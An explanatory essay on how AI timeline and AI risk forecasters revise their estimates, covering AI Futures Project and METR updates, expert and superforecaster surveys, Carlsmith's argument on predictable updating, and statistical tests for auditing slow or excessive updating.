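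Some of the entries also answer different questions. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast was for a "point of no return", and one from 2023 was for when AI could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Journalists made a bigger mistake of this kind in January 2026, when several newspapers, according to the AI Futures Project, compared the group's old *most likely* year with its new *median* dates. The most likely year can come well before the median, because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, so the postponements were smaller than the headlines suggested.

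### The AI Futures Project's model and its 2026 updates

The group bases its forecasts partly on a model of how AI speeds up AI research. The model tracks "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in software. The forecasters use it to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would require, originally by extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons. In the model, software improves faster as AI takes over more coding and research, which brings later milestones closer. The forecasters then adjust the output for anything they think the model misses.

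A forecast date can change because the forecasting model changed, even without new evidence about AI capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) predicted full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's earlier models. A significant reason was that it assumed smaller speed-ups from AI before coding is fully automated. Correcting a mistaken assumption is a good reason to revise a forecast, but it is not evidence of how quickly a forecaster responds to new capability evidence.

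In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for the Automated Coder about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his median from early 2032 to mid-2030. Among the several reasons the AI Futures Project gave was that both had shortened their estimates of the doubling time of time horizons, from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland), partly because new models had kept up the fast trend seen since 2024. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 seemed so impressive. That change removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each, so a good part of his revision came from a judgement about one model, and that judgement didn't follow directly from any benchmark.

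By August, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030. The third author, Brendan Halstead, published a first forecast of January 2029. Lifland and colleagues now preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at leading companies. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, expected an Automated Coder when it reached 20, and assumed that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months. That quantity would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

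The August forecasts were also explicitly conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible. It was unclear whether earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing development. A forecaster who had been allowing for a slowdown would give an earlier date under the new condition without changing their view of the technology, so the condition may account for some of the August revision.

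The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledged that they might have subconsciously picked ones that confirmed their existing views. This bias can make forecasters who use a model slow to update. If they adjust uncertain inputs until the output looks reasonable, the new forecast stays closer to the old one and new evidence has less effect.

### The November surprise

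On November 5, METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the historical pace, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into the AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 to which Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than 4%. (If we measure the 80% share on a logarithmic scale, 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74.)

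The group published new forecasts five days later. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029. This is an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Now every author expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their probabilities that an AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

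Several calculations supported the change. If progress continued at its recent pace, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extrapolating from staff reports of their own productivity gave mid-2028. When the group kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7 in November, the median was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May made the median later. The group described its analysis of why the original model had failed as highly preliminary.

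The estimate that prompted these revisions was uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. With the same 80% share, that would mean an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.3 times. METR reports that both its researchers and Anthropic's were quite unsure how to combine the evidence.

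A forecaster should move only part of the way toward a noisy estimate. Suppose they believe the speed-up is 1.3, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and treat METR's 1.7 as a measurement with a standard deviation of 0.3. The weight on the measurement is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.09) = 0.31, so their estimate should rise to about 1.4. Running the model as though the speed-up were known to be 1.7 would be an overreaction. But this calculation assumes that the forecaster's original uncertainty was about right. If something seems to have happened that had a probability of less than 4% under the model, the model itself may be wrong, which justifies a larger revision.

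### Too fast or too late

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that many people who revised their timelines in November were making up for earlier failures to update and should have done so months before. The AI companies had already described how fast their internal work was going, so Mowshowitz thinks a report from METR should not have been such a shock. Mowshowitz also worries that some people then revised too far, and puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

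The August update gives some support to the charge that forecasters update too slowly. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Corrected for one unusually strong model, these figures implied that uplift minus 1 was doubling about every 3.5 months. Kokotajlo used a doubling time of five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. With 3.5 months, the simple calculation gives November 2027 instead of May 2028. However, Kokotajlo's overall forecast was already November 2027 for other reasons, and staff may well exaggerate how much AI helps them. Discounting the surveys was defensible, and METR's report contained evidence that outsiders did not have in August.

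Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that forecasters have overreacted. Anthropic may have sped up partly because it gave researchers more computing power for experiments, a possibility METR did not rule out. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of this computing power above its trend would make progress 1.24 times as fast, with no extra help from AI.

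Tadepalli also doubts the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times faster. Even a factor of seven would imply that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers, the median respondent would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of using the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies labour is only about 1.3 times as fast, and overall progress 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

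These objections weaken the November revision but don't remove the reason for it. Multiplying Tadepalli's two factors, 1.24 and 1.12, gives 1.39, which would account for METR's lower figure of 1.4 but leave much of the headline figure of 2 unexplained. The OpenAI answers also come from a different company and compare new models with an older model that was already useful, so they probably understate the total help from AI. Tadepalli accepts that the true figure is higher.

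Tadepalli's remaining objection concerns which milestone is being forecast. METR studied AI research. Someone who thinks progress in other fields depends on slow data collection would learn little from that study about when AI could do all white-collar work. They could reasonably bring forward their date for a Superhuman AI Researcher by a year and barely change their date for AGI.

Tadepalli made the clearest reversal in this period, first publishing an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then backing away from it within three weeks of METR's report after more thought and new evidence. The other forecasters have not had time to reverse their revisions or continue them. The AI Futures Project's next revisions should tend to move its timelines later by more than slippage explains if it overreacted, and earlier if it is still catching up. Much of the relevant evidence will arrive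 during 2027, according to the group's forecasts.

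## How risk estimates should respond to capability evidence

A risk forecast is a probability that AI causes a stated harm by a stated date. It depends only partly on when powerful AI is expected to arrive, so forecasters who bring their timelines forward need not raise their risk forecasts just as sharply. Someone can become much more confident that powerful AI will arrive soon and still expect it to be safe.

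### Splitting the forecast by pace of progress

To work out how far a risk forecast should move, we can split it into the chance of each pace of progress and the risk at that pace:

total risk = P(rapid) × risk if rapid + P(slow) × risk if slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a LEAP survey from May and June in which the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A catastrophe means that over a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

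*Introducing LEAP* reports an earlier survey in which the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030. If we use that figure and count everything else as slow progress, the total risk by 2100 is 0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8%. Suppose a series of strong results then raises the chance of rapid progress to 60%.

| Catastrophe by | Risk if slow | Risk if rapid | Total with 23% chance of rapid | Total with 60% chance of rapid |
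|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.29% | 0.63% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 1.9% | 3.4% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

Raising the probability of rapid progress from 23% to 60% takes strong evidence, about five times as likely under rapid progress as under slow. The forecast for 2100 then rises by only three percentage points, and even certainty of rapid progress would raise it no higher than 10%. A modest response can therefore be coherent, but a forecaster who accepted the 60% and stayed at 3.8% would be underreacting by their own numbers. The forecast for 2030 should rise more in relative terms, to more than double, because the rapid scenario accounts for most of the near-term risk.

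The two-case model is a simplification, because the experts gave only 28% to slow progress, leaving about half for something in between. If the in-between case carries a 5% risk, the total starts at 5.3% and rises to about 7.6%, a slightly smaller revision. The 23% for rapid progress is only roughly a probability, since the question asked what share of panellists would pick the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match to reality. The medians may also come from different people, so perhaps no single expert holds this set of numbers.

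### When the risk at a given pace should change

So far the new results have changed only the odds of rapid progress, but they should often change the conditional risks too. LEAP's optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. If rapid progress now looks likely in 2027 instead of 2030, the 10% conditional risk should go up. It should also go up if developers find that they can't reliably control their models, or if a trial shows that AI helps untrained people do something dangerous. It should go down if there is evidence that safeguards work.

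These changes can matter more than the pace of progress. With a 60% chance of rapid progress, raising the risk in that scenario from 10% to 15% brings the total risk to 9.8%. Lowering it from 10% to 5% instead brings the total to 3.8%, which is where it started. A forecaster could therefore see strong evidence of faster progress and be right to leave their risk forecast unchanged, but they should be able to name the reassuring evidence that offset it.

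Two forecasters can also update in opposite directions on the same event. Some of LEAP's panellists expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. They might lower their estimate of catastrophic risk after a minor AI accident, while others would raise theirs because they took the accident as a sign that controls are failing.

A larger expected impact also does not necessarily mean more danger. In the LEAP survey where superforecasters raised their ratings of AI's impact by 2040, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 69.8% of them expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be somewhat or very positive.

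### Worrying in advance

Soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noticed that many people became much more worried about AI after trying the model, even if they had expected AI to improve. He argued that they should have been more worried beforehand.

Someone who thinks much stronger AI will probably arrive, and who would be far more worried if they saw it, should be more worried now if they trust that reaction. This is because the revisions they expect to make to their risk estimate should average zero.

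Suppose GPT-6 has not been released yet, and there is an 80% chance that it will be "scary smart". A forecaster would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% after seeing such a model and at 10% otherwise. Their forecast today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But before seeing the model, they might guess that it would raise their estimate to only 20%, which would make today's forecast 18%. They would then agree to sell a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe for $30, with the sale going ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. After seeing such a model, they would think the ticket was worth $50.

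Carlsmith made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the relevant kind of advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of about 8% (5/65) if such systems are built. He realised that he expected to be more frightened than that when facing machines that surpass humans in science, strategy and persuasion, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

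The same rule limits how much more worried anyone can expect to become. The chance that a probability will grow *x*-fold can't exceed 1/*x*. A forecaster at 1% must give less than a 10% chance to ever reaching 10% or more, because a 10% chance would by itself contribute at least 10% × 10% = 1% to today's average, leaving nothing for the cases where the estimate stays below 10%. Carlsmith applies the limit to David Thorstad, a sceptic who once put the risk at one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give at most one chance in 10,000 to ever seeing evidence that raises it to 0.2%. The limit also applies to pessimists. Someone 99.99% sure of catastrophe should give at most a 1% chance to ever falling to 99%.

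Small predictable rises are still allowed. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and 80% sure there is a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. You should expect to pass that point without seeing a sign, which would make you sure of the waterfall and raise your estimate to 10%. The 20% chance of a fall to zero balances the 80% chance of this two-point rise. Someone who thinks AGI is likely but probably safe is in a similar position and should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches, but a jump to 50% would need another explanation.

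### Fear up close and reassuring news

The weakest premise is that the later reaction deserves trust. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate today. Carlsmith accepts this and says that whether to trust the later reaction is a judgement call. He generally trusts his future self more because his future self will have seen more evidence.

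A forecaster can also partly trust the reaction. In the GPT-6 example, suppose they think the 50% estimate they would make when frightened and the 20% estimate they would make when calmer are equally likely to be right. The conditional risk is then 35%, and today's forecast should be 30%, compared with 18% if they fully trusted the 20% estimate and 42% if they fully trusted the 50% estimate. How much Carlsmith's argument should move someone depends on how often their reactions to evidence seen firsthand have been right.

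New capability evidence may also be reassuring. Carlsmith notes that AI achievements sometimes alarm people less than they had expected, because the achievements are weaker evidence or because life goes on much as before. Someone who expects to be calmer after looking closely should give that calm as much weight now as they would give fear. Sceptics should usually expect to worry less as events bear them out, except in cases like the waterfall.

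One reader of *Predictable updating about AI risk* questioned how predictable the recent progress had been. In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing power used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that pace a single run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025, so some people reasonably expected progress to stall. The true doubling time was roughly six to ten months, and models gained more from extra computing power than early estimates had suggested. GPT-4 was therefore real news to people who had expected a stall.

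Carlsmith's argument is therefore strongest against forecasters who sharply raise their risk estimates after seeing a new model, even though they say it was about what they expected. They may still be right to do so if their old estimate was a careless guess. In that case, Carlsmith advises admitting the mistake and moving to the best current estimate, even if that looks inconsistent.

### What four months of debate changed

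The largest set of risk forecasts from before ChatGPT comes from the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. Rose Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports the median probabilities. "Extinction" in these forecasts includes any fall in the population below 5,000.

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
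| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

After the tournament, some participants also estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. A typical superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 should therefore put the risk at about 1%. That is more than four times the original estimate, but the change would be too small to see on most charts. The comparison is rough because the follow-up question was not limited to extinction caused by AI.

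Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion neither side had materially changed the other's views, even though the organisers paid participants for persuading others. They say this would be puzzling if participants were Bayesians weighing subtle clues, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result can embarrass them for decades. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run.

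In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants suggested more ordinary reasons for the small revisions. One remembered waiting more than a week for replies and struggling with hastily written notes. Another thought written comment threads were a poor way to change minds on such complex subjects. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. If participants saw few good arguments from the other side, their small revisions are weak evidence of stubbornness.

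Even forecasters who respond fully to the same evidence can remain far apart. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and a sceptical group put it at 0.12%. Suppose both groups saw evidence that was five times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. The concerned group should raise its estimate to 56%, and the sceptical group should raise its estimate to only 0.6%. Moving the sceptics to 20% would take evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and few capability results provide evidence that strong.

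### When a stated condition comes true

Forecasters can make their reasoning easier to check by stating in advance how high they would put the risk if AI reached a certain capability. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

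These answers are consistent only if the expert gave AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in time, since 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Most participants expected AI to reach it only after 2030. But when the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the model already matched the virologists.

By their own numbers, the experts should then have raised their estimates most of the way to 1.5%. A smaller rise could be justified if, for instance, they had imagined a model that was also good at many other things, which o3 was not. New safeguards could also justify a smaller rise. In a related scenario, where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. That fell to 0.4% if companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen orders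 and customers. We can't tell how far the experts moved without a second forecast from the same people.

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues collected forecasts from a different panel, of 77 superforecasters and specialists, both before and after a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of novices to complete three core tasks using the internet alone, and 27% with AI as well. In the trial, 6.6% completed them with the internet alone and 5.2% with AI as well, a difference that chance could explain.

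Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their forecast of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Most of the changes were in the direction the surprise warranted, so the panel did respond. The 30 who made no change may have underreacted, but the question also covered accidental laboratory leaks, which have little to do with novices. Forecasts also converged after participants had seen the result and each other's answers, unlike in the XPT. A concrete result may produce more agreement than argument does, though the two exercises differed in many other ways.

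Other evidence about the same danger was less comforting. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that AI can help people with limited training match or exceed experts on biology tasks done at a computer. Forecasters should give this finding a lot of weight if they think knowledge is the main obstacle to misuse, but should give more weight to the trial if they think the main obstacle is hands-on laboratory skill.

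### Agreeing on speed but not on danger

A small survey suggests that capability evidence could resolve much of the disagreement about the pace of AI progress while barely reducing the disagreement about risk. Shortly after GPT-5's release in 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

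The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Participants then gave new estimates, assuming that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median rose only to 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%, closing most of the gap. Assuming a high score on RE-Bench, whose tasks take about a day, changed the estimates little in either group because many participants already expected AI to achieve it by 2027.

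The survey also asked about extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their forecasts by similar proportions when they assumed progress had tripled, but the gap remained, even when they assumed a tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took the acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on whether it did, and thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent the worst outcomes.

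The exact medians are unreliable because there were only 18 participants and their estimates sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. METR describes the results as only suggestive. But the pattern is what we would expect if people disagree mainly about how risky a given pace of AI progress would be. A superforecaster who sees little risk even in fast progress could follow every new benchmark closely, revise their timelines promptly and still report a very low risk.

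### Forecasts that nobody can score in time

Ordinary scoring cannot show whether these risk forecasts were too low or too high. Most concern 2050 or 2100, and if a catastrophe proved the pessimists right, it would be too late to learn from it.

Shorter deadlines hardly help to show which group forecasts better, because the probabilities are so small. In the XPT, the superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030 and the experts gave 99.65%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by 1.003 to 1. Even if none happens by 2100, it will favour them by only about 1.1 to 1.

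So far, forecasters' short-term records offer little help in deciding whose long-term risk estimates to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute compared XPT participants' accuracy on 38 resolved questions with their views on long-term risks and found that the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant. The organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted each other's forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower risk estimates, but superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, whom they may know better.

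Forecasts of smaller harms will resolve sooner and can test whether forecasters understand how capability turns into harm. LEAP's median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, with even odds that any such event comes by 2035. The median expert also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. However, a forecaster who is right about fraud could still be wrong about extinction.

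For catastrophes themselves, we can check only whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent with each other and whether their revisions follow from their stated beliefs. Forecasts that swing back and forth fail this check even before the outcome is known. Another reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated that an efficient forecaster should assign a probability of at most 0.5% to their own estimate moving from 20% to 30% and back ten times. A forecast that passes the check may still be inaccurate, since estimates of 20% and 0.12% can both be coherent.

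Revisions are also meaningful only if the people and the question stay the same. In a survey of the public linked to the XPT, people who gave the risk of extinction as odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. The effect was probably smaller among experts, but it could still be larger than any revision that capability evidence warrants. The XPT experts' 12% in 2022 and the 3.8% calculated from LEAP's 2026 medians came from different panels, so the difference doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI improved. About 42% of the XPT's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common.

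## How to audit a forecaster's updates

An audit compares a forecaster's revisions with the evidence available when they made them. It needs a dated record and a test suited to that record. Another person with the same record should be able to repeat the calculation. The auditor should choose the questions, the period and the test before calculating anything, because someone who tries enough combinations will find one that looks like slow updating.

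### Building the record

An auditor should collect every forecast of one unchanged question, along with the day each person answered. The date of the survey is not enough, because an important result can appear while the survey is open, as METR's figure for Mythos did during LEAP's survey. Any change in the definition, conditions or scale should start a new series. For milestones, the auditor should use the probability of arrival by a fixed year, since median dates drift later when nothing happens.

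An auditor should link each person's answers over time and keep them separate from the average. Dovern and colleagues had to do this by hand for 188,639 growth forecasts, because their data identified forecasters only by name. The Mortgage Bankers Association appeared under three versions of its name, and several banks merged. AI panels have a similar problem when members join or leave. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts, so the average can change a lot just because different people answered. When comparing averages from two dates, the auditor should therefore include only people who answered on both.

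The auditor next lists the evidence that was public on each date, using the figures available then rather than later corrections. The auditor also notes what forecasters already expected, because only the surprising part of a result calls for a revision. Unpublished results go in a separate list, with the names of the panellists who could have seen them.

The final step is to count how many people changed their forecasts at all. Dovern and colleagues found that 80% to 90% of forecasters revised at least once in any three months, far more than we would expect if the average forecast moved slowly because people weren't paying attention. When a forecast stays the same, the record should show whether the forecaster reconsidered it or never returned to the question.

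### Choosing a test

| What the record contains | Test | Sign of slow updating |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical forecasts with known outcomes | Error-on-revision | Positive slope |
| Three or more forecasts, outcome unknown | Revision-on-revision | Positive slope |
| Probabilities revised many times, outcome known | Movement test | Too little movement |
| Stated ranges with known outcomes | Coverage | None on its own |

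Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a forecaster's stated ranges. If someone gives 80% ranges on 20 unrelated questions, about 16 outcomes should fall inside. Eleven or fewer would do so only about 1% of the time by chance, so a forecaster with that result is probably overconfident. But slow updating also lowers coverage, because it leaves the whole range in the wrong place.

An auditor can distinguish slow updating from overconfidence by checking whether outcomes fall above or below the forecast range. An overconfident forecaster who updates properly will miss on both sides, whichever way the last revision went. When a forecaster updates too slowly, outcomes land above the range after the forecast is raised and below it after a cut. If the error-on-revision slope is positive, the auditor can shift each range by the slope times the last revision and recount how many outcomes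 fall inside. Any remaining shortfall in coverage is better evidence of overconfidence than the original shortfall.

An audit may need to test updates on weak and strong evidence separately. Augenblick and colleagues found overreaction to weak evidence and underreaction to strong evidence, and the two could cancel out if the audit fits a single slope to all updates.

### A complete audit of an invented panel

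Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal forecast AI scores on eight tests in different fields. All the numbers in this example are invented. In January all three extend the existing trends, so their forecasts are identical. They forecast again in June, and the actual scores come out in December.

| Test | January, all | June: Ana | June: Ben | June: Cal | Average revision | Outcome | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
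| 1 | 40 | 52 | 44 | 48 | +8 | 54 | +6 |
| 2 | 52 | 55 | 58 | 61 | +6 | 62 | +4 |
| 3 | 35 | 39 | 42 | 36 | +4 | 42 | +3 |
| 4 | 60 | 67 | 61 | 64 | +4 | 64 | 0 |
| 5 | 28 | 27 | 33 | 30 | +2 | 32 | +2 |
| 6 | 45 | 47 | 44 | 50 | +2 | 46 | −1 |
| 7 | 66 | 63 | 66 | 69 | 0 | 66 | 0 |
| 8 | 71 | 69 | 72 | 66 | −2 | 67 | −2 |

The outcomes are known, so we can use the error-on-revision test. The average revision is 3 and the average error is 1.5. For each test, subtract 3 from the revision and 1.5 from the error, and multiply the two results. These products add up to 54. The squares of the adjusted revisions add up to 72, so

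slope = 54 / 72 = 0.75

The fitted line is error = −0.75 + 0.75 × revision. The squared gaps between the actual errors and this line add up to 11.5. Eight observations minus two estimated numbers leaves six degrees of freedom, so

standard error = √(11.5 / 6) / √72 = 0.16

With six degrees of freedom, the 95% confidence interval extends 2.45 standard errors on each side of the slope, from 0.35 to 1.15. If the eight tests are independent, the average forecast underreacted, because the interval excludes zero. A slope of 0.75 implies an information rigidity of 0.75/1.75 = 0.43, so by June the average had made about 57% of the revision that the evidence warranted.

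The same calculation for each person gives slopes of −0.08 for Ana, 0.28 for Ben and 0.02 for Cal. Pooling all 24 forecasts, with a separate intercept for each person, gives a slope of 0.02. Its standard error is about 0.17, adjusted because the three errors on each test share one outcome. The pooled slope shows no sign that the members were slow, but its interval (about −0.4 to 0.4) is also consistent with moderate slowness or overreaction.

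Most likely, the members held different evidence and the average gave each piece too little weight. Real panels can show a smaller gap between the average and individual forecasts. For growth forecasts made shortly before the end of the target year, Dovern and colleagues found that the slope of each revision on the previous one was 0.40 for averages and 0.20 for individuals, so averaging explained only about half of the slowness in their data.

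### The movement test for probabilities

Augenblick and Rabin test updates to a probability *p* by comparing movement (the sum of the squared changes in *p*) with the fall in uncertainty, where uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*). The two are equal on average if the forecaster updates correctly.

The reason is a short piece of algebra. When a forecast moves from *p* to *q*, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

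(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

An efficient forecaster's next forecast *q* equals *p* on average, so the right-hand side averages zero. It is positive when the forecast moves towards 50% and negative when it moves away. The test therefore detects forecasts that drift towards or away from 50% more than they should.

Take a forecast that goes from 10% to 20%, then 40%, and then 100% when the event happens. Movement is 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.41. Uncertainty falls from 0.09 to zero. Movement is more than four times the fall in uncertainty, which looks like wild overreaction. But suppose the event needed three things to go right, with chances of 50%, 50% and 40%. The forecaster would then have been correct at every step, and these are all the paths the forecast could have taken:

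| Path | Chance | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 0% | 50% | 0.01 |
| 10%, 20%, 0% | 25% | 0.05 |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 0% | 15% | 0.21 |
| 10%, 20%, 40%, 100% | 10% | 0.41 |

The four movements, weighted by their chances, average exactly 0.09. We saw the path on which the unlikely event occurred, and it proves nothing about the forecaster. For a forecast that starts at 10%, a single path is evidence against correct updating under Augenblick and Rabin's bound only if its movement exceeds 1.64.

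If a forecaster's probabilities move more than uncertainty falls, on average over many questions, that suggests overreaction, neglect of earlier evidence, or noise in the answers. If they move less, that suggests underreaction or a habit of reading new evidence as support for one's existing view. Overreaction and underreaction can also occur in the same data. In sports betting, Augenblick and Rabin found that movement nearly matched the fall in uncertainty overall, but only because overreaction early in the events offset underreaction near the end.

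The size of a shortfall doesn't directly measure how fast a forecaster updates. The forecaster in the earlier example starts at 10% and should move to 28% after a strong June result or 4% after a weak one, but moves only halfway. Counting the final jump to 0% or 100%, this forecaster's movement averages 0.085 against a fall in uncertainty of 0.09, so ignoring half the news produces a shortfall of only 6%. A forecaster who ignores all of it and stays at 10% until the outcome is known has an average movement of exactly 0.09 and passes the test.

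The movement test would need more than 12,000 independent questions like this one to have an 80% chance of detecting the halfway forecaster at the 5% significance level. The error-on-revision test would need about 470. The movement test does better when people revise many times before the outcome. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received up to 100 signals per question and gave each about 85% of its proper weight. With 100 questions, the movement test detected these forecasters 63% of the time, compared with 14% for a test of whether each revision predicts the next. With ten questions, the movement test detected them only 13% of the time.

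Small samples can also make the test reject forecasters who update correctly. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using the test only if total movement across all questions is at least 3. That takes about 12 resolved questions if the forecasts start at 50%, and about 34 if they start at 10%. When they simulated ten questions starting at 50%, with very strong signals, the test wrongly rejected perfect updaters 35% of the time.

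### How common shocks shrink the sample

The standard error of 0.16 for the invented panel is valid only if each of the eight tests brought separate news. If a single new model caused the rises on tests 1, 2 and 3, a rough correction is to replace those three rows with their average, a revision of +6 and an error of +4.33. The resulting six observations give a slope of 0.63 with a standard error of 0.25. The 95% interval now runs from about −0.1 to 1.3, so we can no longer rule out efficient updating.

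Adding forecasters to a panel does little to increase the number of independent updates. When the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a LEAP question after nine months, 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. Because they were all reacting to the same period, their 264 personal revisions amount to about one independent revision of the panel's view. Any later surprise will push all their errors in the same direction. Comparing the panellists with each other could show whether those who revised further ended up closer to the truth, but not whether the panel as a whole moved far enough.

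A revision-on-revision test uses pairs of successive revisions, and the number of pairs is the number of waves minus two. Three waves give only one pair, which isn't enough to estimate a slope. By a standard approximation, detecting a true slope of 0.5 four times out of five takes about 29 independent pairs, and detecting a slope of 0.3 takes about 85.

More questions help if different news drives them. If the correlation between any two questions is *r*, both in their revisions and in the news that follows, then *k* questions are worth about

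*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*²]

independent ones. The correlation enters squared because the slope depends on the product of one revision and the next piece of news. The table applies this to a panel that answers ten questions every quarter and has a true slope of 0.5.

| Correlation between questions | Independent questions | Waves needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 year |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 12 | 2¾ years |
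| 0.8 | 1.5 | 22 | 5¼ years |
| 1 | 1 | 31 | 7½ years |

Questions about AI benchmarks probably belong in the middle rows, because one strong model can raise many scores at once. A useful test would then take roughly 12 to 22 quarterly waves. These numbers are somewhat optimistic, since estimates of this slope tend to be too low in short series.

Long gaps between waves make slow updating harder to see, because the panel has time to catch up. In the sticky-information model, a panel with a slope of 0.5 between quarterly revisions has a slope of about 0.28 if the organisers ask every nine months. Detecting the smaller slope would take about 100 independent pairs. Asking more often helps until random variation in the answers outweighs the effect of news.

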